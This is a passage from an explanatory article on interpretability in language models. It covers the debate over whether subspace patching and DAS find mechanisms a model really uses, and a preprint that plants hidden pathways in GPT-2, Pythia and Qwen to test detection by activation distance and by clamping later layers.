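2. Patching along the sum of the first two coordinates gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The second patch does not change the coordinate that carries the number. Neither altered state is natural, since natural states all have the form $(x, 0, x)$. But the second is closer to the line of natural states (about 2.4 away, compared with 2.8 for the first), so the misleading patch would get the better distance score.

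Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the name-prediction task described earlier, where the model should predict "Mary" after a sentence that introduces Mary and John and breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to". They used DAS to find one direction in the hidden activations of the layer-8 feed-forward network. Patching it was supposed to make the model act as if the two names had appeared in the opposite order.

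Patching the direction reduced the model's log-odds in favour of the correct name by 46.7% on average, but patching the entire hidden activation of the same feed-forward network raised them by 8%. Part of the activation therefore seemed to carry information that the whole did not. Removing the component of the direction that the network's output matrix ignores shrank the reduction to 13.5%. The hidden activation has many such disconnected directions because the matrix maps 3,072 dimensions to 768, and so ignores at least three-quarters of them.

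A DAS direction in the residual stream passed the same test. Patching it reduced the log-odds by 140.7%, enough to favour the wrong name on average. With the ignored component removed, the reduction was still 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues concluded that subspace patching can work but needs evidence beyond its effect on the output.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They argued that natural states can vary in directions that later layers ignore, so even a direction the model really uses may have an ignored component. They applied the test to the third coordinate of the copying network, the one direction that everybody agrees is genuine. They calculated that removing its ignored component eliminates 80% of the effect, so the test would reject it.

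That calculation is flawed because Wu and colleagues put the remaining component, (0, 0.4, 0.2), into the patching formula without rescaling it to the required length of 1. They say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss even larger, but it restores the whole effect, and the output is 5 again. The misleading direction then passes the test too, because the copying network has only one output and what remains of either direction points the same way. The example is therefore too small to show whether the test works.

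Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that the labels in this example are artificial, since rotating the hidden layer makes the misleading direction play the role of the genuine one. They argue that a real transformer is different because such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as the feed-forward network and the residual stream.

Wu and colleagues also thought the experimental evidence was weak. The feed-forward patch flipped only 4.2% of predictions, which they interpreted as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share this signal, so one component can matter without changing the answer on its own. Their numbers give this some support. Before patching, the log-odds averaged about 3.5, or 33 to 1 in favour of the correct name. Reducing the log-odds by 46.7% leaves odds of roughly 6.5 to 1, which still favour the correct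 name.

The objection to the second experiment is stronger. In it, Makelov and colleagues patched facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. DAS fits parameters to data, so a direction trained on one pair may do nothing more than produce the answer for that pair.

The two groups agreed on much of the data. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, patching the residual stream flipped about 70% of predictions, and patching the feed-forward network flipped 4%. The groups disagreed about whether the feed-forward result was a false discovery or not a discovery at all.

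The disagreement soon narrowed. Atticus Geiger, who had co-written the reply, became a co-author of the conference version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). Its abstract attributes the problem to "naïve approaches" to subspace interventions, though it still argues that dormant pathways should be common. Grant and colleagues later connected the dispute to off-distribution states. Since a dormant direction doesn't vary on natural inputs, any movement along it is a departure by definition. It remained unclear how often interventions in real models succeed by moving activations along dormant directions.

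### Planting hidden pathways in language models

Nobody knows which successes in a real model are genuine, so it is hard to measure how often this happens. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a September 2026 preprint by Beiming Liu and Minjie Chen, avoids this problem by planting hidden pathways in four existing models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

The benchmark has two tasks, each with two possible answers. One is subject-verb agreement, where "The keys near the cabinet" should be followed by "are", not "is". The other is pronoun gender, where "The king from Paris said that" should be followed by "he", not "she".

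Each planted unit reads the input $\tilde{x}$ to a feed-forward network some layers after the intervention and computes

$$a = \text{ReLU}(u \cdot \tilde{x} - b)$$

where $u$ is a chosen direction. Liu and Chen set $b$ slightly above the largest value of $u \cdot \tilde{x}$ on any benchmark prompt, so the unit outputs exactly zero on all of them and the model's answers don't change. An intervention that pushes the state past this threshold activates the unit, which then affects the answer. They planted 24 units at a time. Ordinary directions of variation can trigger half of them if an intervention overshoots, while the other half respond only to directions in which natural states hardly vary.

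The planted units affect the answer through four kinds of pathway. "Silent" pathways write to the output through new units. "Hijack" pathways drive one existing neuron, and "distributed" pathways drive 64 existing neurons. "In-range" pathways drive 128 existing neurons but keep each one within its natural range, so only the combination of activations is unusual.

To check whether a success was genuine, Liu and Chen repeated the intervention with the planted units switched off. If the intervention had produced the intended answer and the answer now changed back, they labelled it a wrong-mechanism success. They ran 1,405,500 interventions, including replications and runs on models without planted pathways. The methods included full patches, mean differences added at varying strengths, and several forms of DAS.

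### Distance at the site of the intervention

Liu and Chen first tested whether the distance of the altered state from natural states could identify the wrong-mechanism successes. They scored each method by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine success, counting a tie as half. Chance level is 0.5, and a lower value means that the method tends to score genuine successes as more suspicious.

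On the gender task, nearest-neighbour distance and the local-PCA residual had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46 across all models and pathway types, so the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural states than the genuine ones. Reversing the score wouldn't fix this, because on the agreement task the AUROCs for the two Pythia models were 0.47 to 0.62. Mahalanobis distance and Grant and colleagues' algorithm did better in some settings but were inconsistent. The algorithm's AUROC ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

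This is probably because a hidden pathway can make a small change sufficient. Half of the planted units that respond to ordinary directions push towards the answer that their input already correlates with, so a slight overshoot can change the decision. Reaching the same answer through the model's own mechanism may take a larger move. Distance better predicted whether a planted pathway supplied most of the decision when failed interventions were included, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.84 for nearest-neighbour distance. Large moves trigger pathways more often overall, but researchers normally want to interpret successful interventions, and among those the relationship weakens or reverses.

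An altered activation's distance from natural states does not by itself determine whether a conclusion drawn from it is valid. Validity also depends on how later layers respond, since they may amplify a small departure or be unaffected by a large one, and on what is being claimed. If changing an activation along some direction changes the model's answer through a planted pathway, the result supports the claim that the direction can control the answer, but not the claim that the model ordinarily uses it. Both claims concern the same altered state, at the same distance from natural states.

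### Clamping the later layers

Liu and Chen propose a test that looks at later layers instead, much like restricting the units in the small ReLU circuit:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and record the range of each later feed-forward neuron at the final token, separately for each answer. The range leaves out the most extreme 0.1% of values at each end.
2. Run the intervention and note which answer the model gives.
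3. Repeat the intervention, but force every neuron to stay within its natural range for that answer. This happens layer by layer, so each layer receives input from the clamped layers before it.
4. Measure how much of the decision disappears.

If $m$ is the difference between the scores of the two answers, and $m_{\text{clamped}}$ is the same difference after clamping, the result is

$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\left(0,\; \text{sign}(m)\,(m - m_{\text{clamped}})\right)}{\text{median natural } |m|}$$

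Suppose the typical natural margin is 3, and an intervention produces a margin of 4 that falls to −1 after clamping. The hidden-pathway contribution (HPC) is the drop divided by the typical natural margin, which is 5/3, or about 1.7, so the intervention relied heavily on unusual activity. If the margin falls only to 3.5, the HPC is about 0.17.

The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four models and both tasks. The last column is for a version that projects each layer's activity onto a local PCA surface, fitted to natural runs with the same answer, and then clamps it.

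| Planted pathway | Nearest-neighbour distance | Clamping | Projection and clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.21–0.61 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Hijack | 0.25–0.60 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Distributed | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| In-range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

Clamping works well on the first three types, where at least some neurons leave their natural range. Liu and Chen regard these mainly as a check that the test works. The silent type is especially easy because its units are always zero on natural prompts, so clamping switches them off, which is almost the same operation that produced the correct labels.

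The in-range pathways are a harder test, and clamping did poorly on most of them. Its AUROC was 0.94 for GPT-2 on the agreement task but only 0.54 on gender, and between 0.39 and 0.70 for the larger models. Adding the projection raised AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 for both Pythia models and for Qwen on agreement. For Qwen on gender, no method was reliably better than chance.

An example from Grant and colleagues shows why such pathways are hard to detect. Let the output be $h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$, where the first two coordinates are always equal on natural inputs and so cancel out. Patching $h_2$ from the natural state (3, 3, −1, −1) into (1, 1, 1, 1) gives (1, 3, 1, 1). The output falls from 1 to −1, matching the source run, but only because the patch breaks the equality between $h_1$ and $h_2$. Each coordinate still has a value that occurs naturally, so limiting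 each to its natural range would not change the patched state.

Individual results in the benchmark can also be unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and some AUROCs changed by up to 0.21. They therefore report averages over many configurations. They used three random seeds for each larger model but only one for the main GPT-2 runs. The preprint is very new, so other groups haven't had much time to check it.

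### When the search itself finds the pathway

DAS is particularly vulnerable because it searches for whatever direction produces the intended answer. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with silent, hijack or distributed pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on the gender task got more than half of their decision margin from the planted units. On the agreement task, the share was at most about 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen. DAS seems to use a hidden pathway when that is easier than using the model's own mechanism.

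They also prevented DAS from using the direction it had found in the unmodified model or the 32 directions of greatest variance. If the model's own gender signal lies in those directions, DAS should fail. DAS still succeeded in about 8% to 26% of gender examples with the same three types of pathway, and 76% to 100% of those successes came mostly from the planted units. This reproduces the effect that Makelov and colleagues described, in a setting where the correct explanation is known. A high success rate for DAS is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the direction DAS finds.

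On the gender task in GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers during training reduced the share of ordinary DAS's successes that relied mostly on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%. The success rate also fell, from 94% to 98% without the penalty to 87% to 89% with it. The penalty didn't fix the restricted version of DAS, in which at least 92% of the remaining gender successes still relied on the pathways. It also differs from the earlier counterfactual-latent loss, which keeps the altered state itself close to natural ones.

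### Models without planted pathways

Planted pathways show what a test can detect but not how common hidden pathways are in ordinary models. Liu and Chen therefore applied the clamping test to unmodified models and counted successes with an HPC above 1, meaning that unusual activity supplied more than a typical natural margin. This count gave the figure cited earlier, at most 0.8% for standard interventions.

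Restricted DAS gave similarly reassuring results in Pythia-6.9B. When Liu and Chen excluded only the direction of greatest variance and the original DAS direction, it succeeded in 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task, but none of its 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. They suggest that the genuine signal extends over more directions than they removed. That would support Wu and colleagues' argument that an unexpected success may be a real discovery about a distributed representation.

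Qwen was the exception. With the same restriction, 49 of 154 successes on agreement and 10 of 71 on gender had an HPC above 1, all from interventions at the final token in layer 20. The neurons involved are active on natural prompts but had left their usual range, unlike the dormant units planted in the silent pathways. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because an unmodified model has no switch that could confirm the explanation. Clamping can also exaggerate how much a decision depends on unusual activity if later layers react to the clamping itself.

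The number of successes makes both results look more certain than they are, because each configuration trains one direction and applies it to many examples. The 2,232 Pythia successes come from at most 36 learned directions, and Qwen's 49 candidates on agreement come from at most three.

The low rates also cover only pathways that the test can detect. In models with planted pathways, an HPC above 1 identified 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when neurons left their natural range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within it. An unmodified model could therefore contain many in-range pathways and still show a low rate. The test also covers only feed-forward neurons at the final token, so it could miss a pathway that runs through attention. It needs a small set of known answers to define the natural ranges, and Liu and Chen applied it only to choices between two options, which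 excludes most of what language models generate.

These results also do not settle how common the original illusion is. Liu and Chen altered the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues already considered illusions less likely. The disputed GPT-2 direction was inside a feed-forward network, and the clamping test has not yet been applied to patches there.
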